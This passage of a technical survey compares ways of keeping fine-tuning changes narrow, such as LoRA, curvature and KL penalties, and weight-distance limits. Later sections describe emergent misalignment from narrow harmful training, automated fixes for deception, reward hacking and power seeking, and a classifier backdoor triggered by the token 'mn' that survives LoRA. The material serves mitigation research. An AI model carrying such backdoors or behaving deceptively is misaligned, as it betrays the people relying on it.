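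Shuttleworth and colleagues also report that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when models were trained on six classification tasks. Both methods reached about the same accuracy on these tasks, so LoRA didn't forget less simply because it had learned less. But the study used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, and a lower one might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting.

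The order reversed when RoBERTa learned six tasks one after another. After each task, Shuttleworth and colleagues merged the LoRA change into the weights and started a fresh adapter. At every rank, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and it forgot fastest at the lowest ranks. LoRA trained effectively here, unlike in the BERT study, which this result appears to contradict. It could change all the linear layers, and its learning rate at rank 8 was 0.00015, more than seven times the rate in the BERT study. Each task added new intruder dimensions, and because every new adapter started from the merged weights, nothing limited the total change.

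### Adding a curvature penalty to LoRA

If low rank doesn't choose harmless directions, a penalty can. LaLoRA, from *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), estimates how sharply the loss on older material curves along each LoRA weight, and charges more for moving the sensitive ones. It applies the curvature idea behind CrispEdit to a low-rank change, as a penalty instead of a projection. In the simplest version, which ignores interactions between weights, the training loss gains a term of the form

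λ Σ hᵢ (wᵢ − μᵢ)²

where wᵢ is a LoRA weight, μᵢ its reference value and hᵢ the estimated curvature. Setting every hᵢ to the same number gives an ordinary squared-distance penalty.

With λ at zero, the method is plain LoRA, which improved on the new task but lost much of its performance on the old material. The simple curvature penalty improved retention by roughly four percentage points. Raising λ reduced forgetting further, but the model learned less or more slowly. A developer can therefore adjust λ to trade learning against retention without changing the rank. The runs at λ = 0 confirm that low rank alone had left avoidable forgetting.

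LaLoRA needs data to estimate the curvature. The original training text is often unavailable, so it uses other datasets instead, and a broader set of them led to less forgetting. For the marathon fix, that would mean including text about other record holders, because the penalty doesn't protect a weight if none of the examples depend on it.

The same kind of penalty works with full fine-tuning, where it is called elastic weight consolidation. The BERT study included it as a baseline, using curvature estimates to protect the earlier tasks. At the strongest setting, forgetting fell to 15.5% and final accuracy was 67.0%, higher than with plain full fine-tuning or LoRA. A penalty fifty times weaker gave 16.4% and 66.2%. Forgetting barely changed between the two settings, but accuracy was still rising at the strongest one, so a stronger penalty might well have done better.

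## Which measure of change predicts side effects

Distance limits and penalties are based on the assumption that a model forgets less when its weights move less. Some papers also use distance as evidence about forgetting. *RAFT* (2026), for example, reports that its training method left a 3-billion-weight model 12.6% closer to its initial weights than ordinary fine-tuning did, and treats this as an advantage, while noting that distance isn't the only factor. However, ROME moves the weights further than the smallest change that would work, and affects how the model handles ordinary text less than that change would. Distance may therefore be a poor guide to forgetting, and a developer might do better to limit something else.

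Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared weight distance with other measures of change. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model produces itself, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from elsewhere. The best predictor they found was

the average over new-task inputs of Σ π₀ ln(π₀/π)

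where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the initial and the new model give to each answer, and the sum runs over the answers. This is the KL divergence of the initial model from the new one, which they call forward KL. It uses no data from the old tasks, so a developer can compute it without knowing what the model might forget.

### A task with many right answers

Most of the evidence comes from a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones. It had ten outputs, one for each digit, and any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit. The network could therefore reach 100% accuracy in many ways, such as always answering 0 for even digits or spreading its probability over all five. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.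 They tested five training methods at 15 learning rates each and included checkpoints from partway through training, which gave about 500 results per method. They mention no frozen weights or distance limit, though one method included a KL penalty.

When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, the results for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

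They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. Forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the looser fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. That is plausible, but forward KL may also explain less of the forgetting in a language model than in a small network.

### Weight distance against other predictors

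The next table gives the R² of a quadratic fit for each measure. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL of the initial model from the new one (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL of the new model from the initial one (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
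| Weight change, Fisher-weighted Euclidean distance | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes (L1) | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Change in internal activations, Euclidean | 0.55 |

All these figures come from the digit task. Comparing the 0.58 for weight distance with the 0.71 for language models would be a mistake, because the paper gives no R² for weight distance in language models. The table leaves out the two norms that Zhu and colleagues tried as limits, the elementwise norm and the unweighted Frobenius norm.

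The Fisher-weighted distance has a surprisingly low R² of 0.58. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the old task's inputs, the clothing images. For small changes, half the squared Fisher-weighted distance approximates the KL divergence on those images, so the distance should predict forgetting on them well. Many runs may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold, or the estimate of the Fisher matrix may have been rough.

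Limiting a measure can reduce forgetting within one training method even if the measure predicts forgetting poorly across methods. Suppose that supervised runs forget 10 points at a weight distance of 1 and 20 points at a distance of 2, while reinforcement learning runs forget 1 and 2 points at the same distances. Over all four runs, distance explains only 13% of the variance in forgetting, but halving the distance halves the forgetting under either method. In Zhu and colleagues' single-block runs on BERT-Base, too, the model forgot more of the other facts each time the limit was loosened. The table is therefore good evidence against using weight distance to compare training methods, but much weaker evidence against limiting it within one method.

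Shenfeld and colleagues also explain the sparse weight changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. Their own runs used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with fewer than three significant digits, so small updates were lost to rounding. When they trained with 32-bit numbers instead, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

The same rounding can interfere with a distance limit. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 stored in that format couldn't move at all under Meng and colleagues' GPT-J limit of 0.00005. A tight elementwise limit therefore needs weights stored at higher precision.

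### Does a smaller KL cause less forgetting?

A third factor, such as the learning rate, could produce this correlation by increasing both KL and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they changed KL deliberately. For each digit image, they calculated the fully correct label distribution closest to the initial network's outputs, which they call the oracle distribution, and drew training labels from it.

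Suppose the initial network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 for an image of a 4, and the odd digits a total of 0.2. The closest correct distribution gives the odd digits zero probability and rescales the rest, so each even digit gets 0.2. Its KL divergence from the initial distribution is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. Labelling all images of even digits as 0 is equally correct, but the divergence for this image is then ln(1/0.16) ≈ 1.83.

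The network forgot less after supervised training on the oracle labels than after reinforcement learning, and this supervised training gave the best trade-off between the two tasks of all the methods. In another test, a network given supervised training on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks, within noise. So, at least on this task, the advantage of reinforcement learning came from the answers it led the network to learn, not from the algorithm.

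The oracle experiment is good evidence that choosing nearby answers reduces forgetting. It doesn't show that KL matters instead of weight distance, because nearby labels also produce smaller initial gradients, which change the weights less. The size of the gradient depends on the absolute gaps between the network's probabilities and those of the labels. In the example, these gaps add up to 0.4 for the oracle labels and 1.68 for the all-zero labels, so the oracle gradient starts about a quarter as large. The paper doesn't report how far the weights moved in the oracle runs. Training with the same labels at several fixed weight distances would separate the effect of KL from that of weight distance.

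Language models can get some of this benefit without an oracle. Shenfeld and colleagues had a model write its own answers to science questions and trained it only on the correct ones. It retained old abilities about as well as a model trained with full reinforcement learning, which also penalises wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning left the trade-off between learning and forgetting similar in most settings, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. An explicit KL limit may therefore add little when the training answers are already close to what the model would write.

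This option is less useful for the marathon fix, which has only one right answer. Suppose the initial model gives "Sawe" a probability of 0.0001 and the corrected model must give it 0.9. The forward KL on that prompt is then at least 2.3, whichever method makes the change. In the digit task, KL could help predict side effects because networks with the same accuracy could differ greatly in KL. Models that have all learned to answer "Sawe" can differ less in KL on the prompt itself, so KL on that prompt is probably a poor predictor of which of them has forgotten Assefa.

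### Mixed results on other tasks

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the relation on a task closer to correcting facts. They trained models on one of two document collections: KUP, with 5,000 invented news passages about changes in the world, or BioASQ, with 3,226 biomedical documents. For each model, they correlated KL per token on the training documents with forgetting in instruction following and in mathematics. The runs included full fine-tuning and LoRA, and none had a distance limit.

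| Model and forgotten ability | Correlation on KUP | Correlation on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | +0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | +0.51 | −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | +0.50 | −0.40 |

On KUP, models with a larger KL tended to forget more. On BioASQ, the relation was reversed in three of the four cases. But each correlation comes from only six runs, as the paper acknowledges. With six runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the eight does. A measured value of +0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.9. These results show that the relation isn't strong enough to appear reliably in a handful of runs, but they don't refute it.

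One training method might account for the negative signs. Each model was trained on its own rewordings of the documents, which should keep KL fairly low. But on BioASQ, this method caused the largest drop in instruction following of any fine-tuning variant, from 80.7% to 71.2% in Qwen and from 85.3% to 75.3% in Llama. With six runs, one such case can reverse a correlation. The paper doesn't list the KL of each method, so this explanation is a guess.

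Larger comparisons also disagree. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that forgetting rose steadily with KL on new-task prompts when whole models were fine-tuned with several supervised and reinforcement learning methods. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) found a much weaker relation among 27 rank-16 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, each trained to match a frozen copy of the model that had extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The rank correlation between KL and the change in accuracy on five older benchmarks was −0.19 for KL per token and −0.48 for KL summed over the whole answer. A negative correlation means that more KL went with more forgetting.

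The adapters ranked quite differently by KL per token than by KL per answer, because their average answer lengths varied from 5 to 622 tokens. One adapter trained on logic problems had a KL of 4.10 per token, the highest of all, but only 20.6 per answer. Another, trained on mathematics, had 0.09 per token and 40.4 per answer. Anyone who proposes a KL limit therefore has to state whether it applies per token or per answer. The correlations may also be weak because there was little change to predict, since average accuracy on the older benchmarks never changed by more than 3.0 points.

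### What a small KL guarantees

A theorem does link KL to side effects. Suppose that a benchmark gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. If the total variation between two models' answers to a prompt is t, their expected scores on that prompt can't differ by more than t. Pinsker's inequality, which also appeared in the bound on forgetting per training step, limits the total variation to √(KL/2). Together these give

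|new expected score − old expected score| ≤ √(KL/2)

A KL of 0.02 limits the change to √0.01 = 0.10, so a model that scored 70% before the fix will still score at least 60% after it. The inequality holds for either direction of KL. It also holds for a whole benchmark when KL is averaged over its prompts, because the average of the square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.

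Khan and colleagues apply this argument to forgetting but state the limit as √(2 × KL), which is twice as large and gives 0.20 in the example. Their limit is looser because their proof treats the score as if it could range from −1 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every score doesn't change the difference between the models, but it reduces the largest possible absolute value to 0.5, which gives the tighter limit.

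The tighter version of the bound can't be improved much. If a fix lowers a model's probability of giving the right answer from 0.5 to 0.4, the forward KL is 0.0204. The bound then allows a change of at most 0.101, and the actual change is 0.1.

The bound is far less useful for long answers because it uses the KL of the whole answer. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a version for answers of up to H tokens, in which the limit is proportional to √(H × average KL per token). If each token contributes 0.02, a one-token answer has the limit of 0.10 calculated above. At 100 tokens, the limit is √(100 × 0.02/2) = 1, which guarantees nothing about a score that can't exceed 1. Keeping the KL of a whole 100-token answer to 0.02 would allow an average of only 0.0002 per token.

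### The bound and the correlation use different inputs

The Pinsker bound limits the loss on a benchmark by the KL *on that benchmark's prompts*. The correlation that Shenfeld and colleagues found uses KL on the new task, which the theorem doesn't relate to KL on the benchmark. A model that stored every answer in a separate table entry could replace Kiptum with Sawe with a large KL on the marathon prompt and zero KL everywhere else. A model could also keep its answers on the new task and lose all its others. The correlation can hold only if training on one task tends to change the outputs on others by a related amount, which depends on how the tasks share weights. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why larger shifts on the new task damage old abilities.

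The digit task offers a clue. When a training step changed the digit outputs more, its weight change also tended to align more closely with the direction that would most increase the error on clothing. But this result comes from one small network with two tasks, and other combinations of tasks may overlap less.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive forgetting exactly in a simplified model, where a fraction β of the model's outputs belongs to an old behaviour and the rest to a new one. If the two behaviours never produce the same output, and the model already represents the new one correctly, the training loss on new examples alone is

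ln(1/(1 − β))

This is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1 and zero when β is zero. Training on new examples therefore keeps lowering the loss by removing the old behaviour, even though the model already knows both the old and new behaviours. The paper also calls this objective forward KL, but the objective measures the distance from the training data to the model, whereas forward KL in *RL's Razor* measures the distance from the initial model to the new one.

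In this simplified model, old and new outputs compete for the same total probability, but answers to different prompts do not. The probabilities for the pole vault prompt add up to one regardless of the marathon prompt, so editing the marathon answer can lower the probability of "Duplantis" only through weights that the two prompts share. The derivation explains well how a model can lose alternative answers to the same question, but not why it would forget a different fact.

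*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) provides evidence that the choice of inputs matters. It compares two ways of using LoRA with a third method that adds a memory for short runs of tokens, and it measures change in the model's internal representations instead of KL. The memory method changed representations of generic text the least, but tied for worst at forgetting learned tasks. Change measured on each old task's own inputs correlated closely with forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.85 over 18 combinations of task and method. Measuring change on general text could similarly miss the damage from a marathon fix if it mainly affects other athletics records.

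Some later theoretical work assumes that the relation on new-task inputs holds. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, uses it to derive that a certain kind of training causes additional forgetting. Such conclusions are only as reliable as the correlation on the tasks in question.

### Limiting the weights or limiting the outputs

A distance limit needs no prompts, and it bounds how much the model's behaviour can change on every input, including untested ones. But the bound is loose, since in the earlier MLP example the worst input could move the layer's output over a hundred times as far as a typical one. Working out how much accuracy could be lost would require following that movement through all the later layers, where the worst-case estimate quickly becomes too large to be useful.

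A KL limit requires a set of prompts and the initial model's output probabilities on them. The Pinsker bound converts it into a limit on lost accuracy for those prompts, however far the weights have moved, but guarantees nothing for other kinds of prompts. Even for prompts in the set, a limit on average KL has the same weakness as Zhu and colleagues' limit on average loss. Changing the probabilities of Assefa and Sawe from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a forward KL of 1.76, so an average limit of 0.02 over 1,000 prompts would allow 11 such reversals if nothing else changed.

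A program can enforce a limit on weight change more strictly than a limit on KL. Clamping keeps the weights within a set distance of their initial values, but no equally simple operation finds the nearest weights that keep KL below 0.02. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty to the training loss, or measure KL at each checkpoint and reject checkpoints that exceed the limit.

A penalty can fail if it covers the wrong inputs. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a fairly strong KL penalty to full fine-tuning. The table gives their results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B on KUP. No run had a distance limit.

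| Training | New knowledge | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| Full fine-tuning with KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |

The penalty recovered only about 4 of the 15 points lost in instruction following and 3 of the 25 lost in mathematics. The KL was probably computed on the training documents, in which case the training objective did not directly penalize changes in the model's answers to mathematics problems. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the same penalty prevented nearly all the decline in mathematics, but the model scored 7 points lower on the new knowledge.

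Lowering the learning rate protected Qwen2.5-7B much better but reduced new knowledge by 4.6 points. Full fine-tuning at the lower rate also beat LoRA on all three measures. LoRA used the higher rate, which Padmanabhan and colleagues had chosen for the whole group of methods. That rate is still lower than usual for LoRA, so this comparison doesn't show what a well-tuned LoRA run would achieve.

For the marathon fix, a KL limit would be most useful on questions about the women-only record, other race distances and former record holders, along with some general text. This set should exclude the fix's own prompt and its rephrasings, since the model has to change its answers there. Developers can choose prompts the same way to keep a trained behaviour narrow. Checking a few hundred nearby prompts with short answers would take little computation, but someone has to think of them, and a limit on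 how far the weights move still restricts the model on the questions they leave out.

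## Experiments that correct behaviour rather than facts

A model may name Sawe as the marathon record holder and then switch to Kiptum as soon as a user insists. Editing the fact again would not help, because the model's first answer was already correct. This is sycophancy, a tendency to drop a correct answer to agree with the user. ROME needs a subject whose key it can edit, and sycophancy has no such subject because it can appear in a conversation about anything.

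The fix should also generalise much further than a factual correction. Correcting the marathon record shouldn't change the model's answer about the pole vault record, but a model that learns to keep its answers about athletics when a user wrongly disagrees should do the same in medicine and arithmetic. It should still change its answer when the user is right. Two conversations that require opposite responses can differ by a single name, so the fix has to depend on whether the user's claim is true. Researchers mostly make such changes with gradient training, often LoRA.

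### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on harmful examples from one narrow domain can make it misaligned in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the first results came out had not expected this. The effect doesn't require a large change to the model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with rank-1 LoRA adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

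In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Soligo and Turner then tried to keep the change narrow. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, with no distance limit. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Although this experiment introduced a fault, correcting one raises the same question of how far the effects of training in one domain spread.

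Adding good advice from other domains to the training data did not solve the problem. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. At a dilution of one to twelve, it no longer gave misaligned answers to general questions, but it also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow behaviour.

A KL penalty did work. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a parallel one in another domain, such as finance, and training penalised any divergence from the initial model's outputs on the rewritten examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. The method worked for LoRA at ranks 1 and 32 and for a steering vector (a single trained vector added to a layer's output), each at layer 24 of 48. This penalty applied directly to the neighbouring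 behaviour that had to stay the same, whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues' penalty probably covered only the training documents.

With a smaller penalty coefficient, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but began to when Soligo and Turner scaled up the trained parameters. The weaker penalty had not removed the broad behaviour, only kept it too weak to show. Scaling up a finished change and testing it again takes little compute, and could be used to check any LoRA fix.

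### Why a distance limit may favour the broad change

To find out why training tends to produce the broad solution, Soligo and Turner took pairs of narrow and broad models, scaled each trained change up and down, and measured the loss on the medical examples at each size. The narrow change typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the broad change's. Random noise in the trained parameters also degraded the narrow solution more. When training continued without the KL penalty, the narrow models became broadly misaligned.

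A narrow change in behaviour can require moving the weights further than a broad one. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. The first input is active on every request for advice and the second only on medical requests, so a medical request gives (2, 1) and any other request for advice gives (2, 0). The training examples require the output on medical requests to change by 1.

| | Smallest change | Narrow change |
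|---|---|---|
| Weight change | (0.4, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| Length | 0.45 | 1 |
| Effect on medical prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on other prompts | 0.8 | 0 |

The smallest change uses the input that is already strong, which medical prompts share with all the others. A distance limit of 0.5 would allow this change but rule out the narrow one. Adding a strong KL penalty on the other prompts wouldn't make the fix work under that limit, because the largest narrow change the limit allows, (0, 0.5), achieves only half the needed correction.

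A limit on weight distance may therefore favour the broad change, which is a problem if the aim is to keep a fix within one domain. A limit on KL divergence from the initial model would tend to favour the narrow change, because the broad solution had about twice the KL divergence on both medical and general questions.

This is an inference, since the experiment compared norms without imposing a limit. The experiment also covered changes at only one layer, for one harmful behaviour. It compared the norms at which each solution fits the training data best, which may not be the norms at which the two solutions give bad medical advice equally often. A very tight limit would suppress both solutions. For a fix to sycophancy, a broad change might be welcome if it makes the model more truthful in general and not just more stubborn.

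It is unclear why the broad solution fits even the *medical* examples better. One of the researchers suggests, in the comments under the post, that a narrow model has to apply a condition ("if this is medical") and incurs a large loss whenever the condition fails. For example, if the broad model gives every training answer a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69. If the narrow model gives 95% of the answers a probability of 0.6, but fails to recognise the medical context in the rest and gives those 0.001, its average probability is higher but its loss is 0.83. A reader objects that language models have no trouble recognising a medical question. Another reader finds the result unsurprising because, in their experience, a model learns a change of personality more easily than a rule about when to behave differently.

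The 40% figure also deserves some caution. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that such rates depend on a small set of questions, the model that judges the answers and the chosen thresholds, and that a loss of capability can be counted as misalignment. In their tests of eight models and thirteen training sets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways.

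*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in length between the well-behaved and misaligned training responses. When the lengths were equal, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Anyone who corrects a behaviour with a handful of examples should check that the good answers aren't shorter or longer than the bad ones.

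### Fixing behaviour automatically with LoRA

A developer who wants to fix sycophancy has to find many situations in which it occurs, along with similar ones in which the model should behave as before. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates this work. The system starts from one example of the unwanted behaviour and proposes hypotheses about what triggers it, each differing from an earlier one in at most two respects. For every hypothesis, it writes 20 queries that should trigger the behaviour and 20 benign counterparts. In the sycophancy data, the benign counterparts are conversations where the model's first answer was wrong and the user corrects it. An agent then fine-tunes the model repeatedly with LoRA, using the results of earlier runs to choose the rank, learning rate and data mixture.

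The targets were a failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most 1% on capability benchmarks and, within those limits, as few unnecessary refusals or hedges as possible. There was no stated limit on weight distance. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on outside benchmarks. Lower is better for sycophancy, and higher is better for the other three.

| Fix | Target behaviour | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
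| Sycophancy | 68.0% → 42.0% | 52.9% → 52.4% | 31.5% → 33.5% |
| Political neutrality | 45.7% → 70.4% | 52.9% → 52.4% | 31.5% → 31.2% |

The capability scores barely moved, but their margins of error are over two points, too wide to rule out a loss of more than 1%. Sycophancy fell much further on the system's own test conversations. On hypotheses held out from training, the failure rate was 5.3%, and the model wrongly resisted a valid correction in 1.1% of cases. The 42.0% score on the outside benchmark isn't directly comparable because the tests differ, but it suggests that the behaviour was only partly fixed.

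LoRA contributed little to preserving the model's capability. When Zhang and colleagues reused their hand-tuned Qwen settings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, even though they still trained with LoRA and 15% of the data was ordinary requests. The agent avoided this drop by raising the share of ordinary requests to 85%. Because this left little of the training data for the fix, the failure rate fell by only a little over two points.

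The ordinary data works much like a KL penalty, because its answers come from the initial model itself. If π₀ and π are the probabilities that the initial and the new model give to an answer, the expected training loss on answers drawn from π₀ is

−Σ π₀ ln π = −Σ π₀ ln π₀ + Σ π₀ ln(π₀/π)

The first term on the right is a constant, and the second is the forward KL from the last section, measured on ordinary prompts. The mixture the agent chooses therefore determines how heavily training penalises changes in the model's behaviour on those prompts. Qwen and Llama needed very different mixtures, which suggests that this setting should be chosen separately for each model.

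### Choosing fixes by testing them

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a more ambitious project, in which AI systems invent the training method as well. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 one failure at a time, such as deception. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly read the literature, wrote a training program, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score from a separate evaluator.

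The evaluator scores each fix on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it computes the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the fix closed. It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. This favours fixes that generalise within the domain. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the results did not generalise.

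The best methods closed these shares of the gap:

| Failure | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
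| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high, since each is the best of many noisy scores (between 44 and 221 methods per failure). But for all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to larger models. The low figure for sycophancy fits the result for A3. Sycophancy may be one of the harder behaviours to correct, perhaps because the model has to distinguish right corrections from wrong ones.

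To catch side effects, the evaluator also tests general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. The evaluator rejects a method, whatever its safety score, if the 95% confidence interval for the new model's score on any of these lies entirely below the interval for the old model's score. This rule is lenient. On a 500-question benchmark where a model gets about 60% right, each interval extends about 4.3 points either side of the score, so a fix could lower the score by eight points and still pass.

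Even so, the check was hard to pass. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures. Human ideas passed the check with a score above zero for only four of the seven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try repeatedly, so this is stronger evidence about the value of repeated testing than about who has better ideas.

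The rules allow any kind of intervention on the weights, and neither the score nor the check depends on how far the weights move. The ten results therefore support choosing a fix by its measured effects. They can't show whether the winning models would have done better or worse under a distance limit.

### When a fix moves the weights too little

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger may hope that ordinary fine-tuning will happen to erase the behaviour. Forgetting is then the goal, and the danger is that training leaves too much of the model unchanged, whereas in the cases so far the danger was a change that reached too far.

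*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) studies classifiers with such backdoors. One trigger is the meaningless token "mn", which makes the model choose the attacker's label. Luong and Chen then fine-tune the model on clean examples without triggers. The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which the attack still works after full fine-tuning, LoRA and RoRA, their modified form of LoRA.

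| Model | Film reviews | Product reviews | Grammar judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6 / 99.7 / 7.5 | 43.2 / 92.6 / 2.7 | 99.6 / 100 / 4.9 |
| RoBERTa | 13.8 / 99.7 / 6.5 | 46.1 / 99.9 / 7.3 | 99.9 / 100 / 5.7 |
| LLaMA | 33.7 / 100 / 2.3 | 99.6 / 100 / 4.4 | 100 / 100 / 30.2 |

LoRA left the backdoor almost intact in all nine cases. Full fine-tuning weakened it more in five of them but made almost no difference in the other four, so it doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either.

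A common explanation is that LoRA's rank is too low. Luong and Chen argue that its changes are too *small*, with a spectral norm far below that of the initial weights. For a linear classifier, they prove that the correct label wins on a triggered input if one multiplies the update by more than

(ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the spectral norms of the initial matrix and of the update. ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor pushes towards the attacker's label, and ρ_eff measures how much more the update supports the clean task than it responds to the trigger. If ρ_bd = ρ_eff, σ_pre = 10 and σ_Δ = 0.5, the update has to grow more than twentyfold.

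Experiments with LLaMA are consistent with this. Scaling up a finished LoRA update had no effect on the backdoor at small factors, but larger factors sharply reduced the attack rate. The largest, 128, also reduced accuracy on clean inputs. RoRA rescales the update in the top three layers until its spectral norm equals that of the initial weights, which is nearly the opposite of a tight distance limit. It also randomly drops some of the initial weights during training, so that the update has to learn more of the task, and penalises overlap between the update and the initial matrix's main directions. Dropping weights alone cut the attack rate from 99.7% to 10.3% in RoBERTa on film reviews, so direct rescaling isn't the only way to weaken a backdoor.

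The comparison is uneven because the figures for full fine-tuning and plain LoRA come from an earlier study, while those for RoRA are the best of several runs. The table also gives no distances for full fine-tuning, so it doesn't prove that distance explains the difference between the two methods. Another likely factor is that the poisoned models already classified many clean examples correctly. BERT got 86% of the product reviews right before any fine-tuning, which left little error for training to correct by moving the weights.

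A developer who knows the trigger is in a much better position, because training on examples that pair it with the right answer makes removing the triggered behaviour part of the objective. Even a small, well-aimed change might then be enough, though none of these runs tested that.

### Repairing damage that is already in the weights

Distance limits have a more basic problem here because they keep the model close to its initial weights, which already contain the backdoor. If planting the backdoor moved the weights by a distance of 1, a repair limited to 0.5 can't move them all the way back.

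Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, compared two repairs on five small models whose undamaged weights they had kept. They added a rank-one disturbance to 64 columns of an MLP matrix in each of two layers, which ruined the decoder models' answers on a task of completing sentences with adjectives. The first repair used a formula to estimate the direction of the disturbance and remove everything along it from those columns, with a language model choosing the settings. The second was rank-4 LoRA, trained for 25 steps on 32 examples.

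In the next table, distance is how far the weights remain from the *undamaged* weights, as a share of the damage. KL compares the model's outputs with those of the undamaged model on 50 factual prompts. Accuracy is measured on sentences with new wording.

| Model and repair | Accuracy | KL | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, undamaged | 76.6% | 0 | 0 |
| SmolLM2, formula | 75.0% | 0.007 | 0.07 |
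| SmolLM2, LoRA | 75.5% | 2.226 | 1.01 |
| SmolLM2, formula then LoRA | 89.1% | 0.065 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, undamaged | 45.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, formula | 44.8% | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 78.7% | 2.431 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, formula then LoRA | 84.9% | 0.042 | 0.11 |

On SmolLM2, the formula and LoRA restored task performance equally well, but only the formula returned the model to its original state. LoRA compensated for the fault without removing it, so its distance stayed at about 1 and its answers on unrelated facts remained far from the original. Testing only the target behaviour would not have revealed this difference.

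LoRA did not cause all of the divergence. The same kind of adapter caused only a small KL when applied after the formula had removed the fault. In BERT, however, KL rose from 0.022 after the formula to 1.437 after LoRA training on top of it, so LoRA training itself did considerable damage there.

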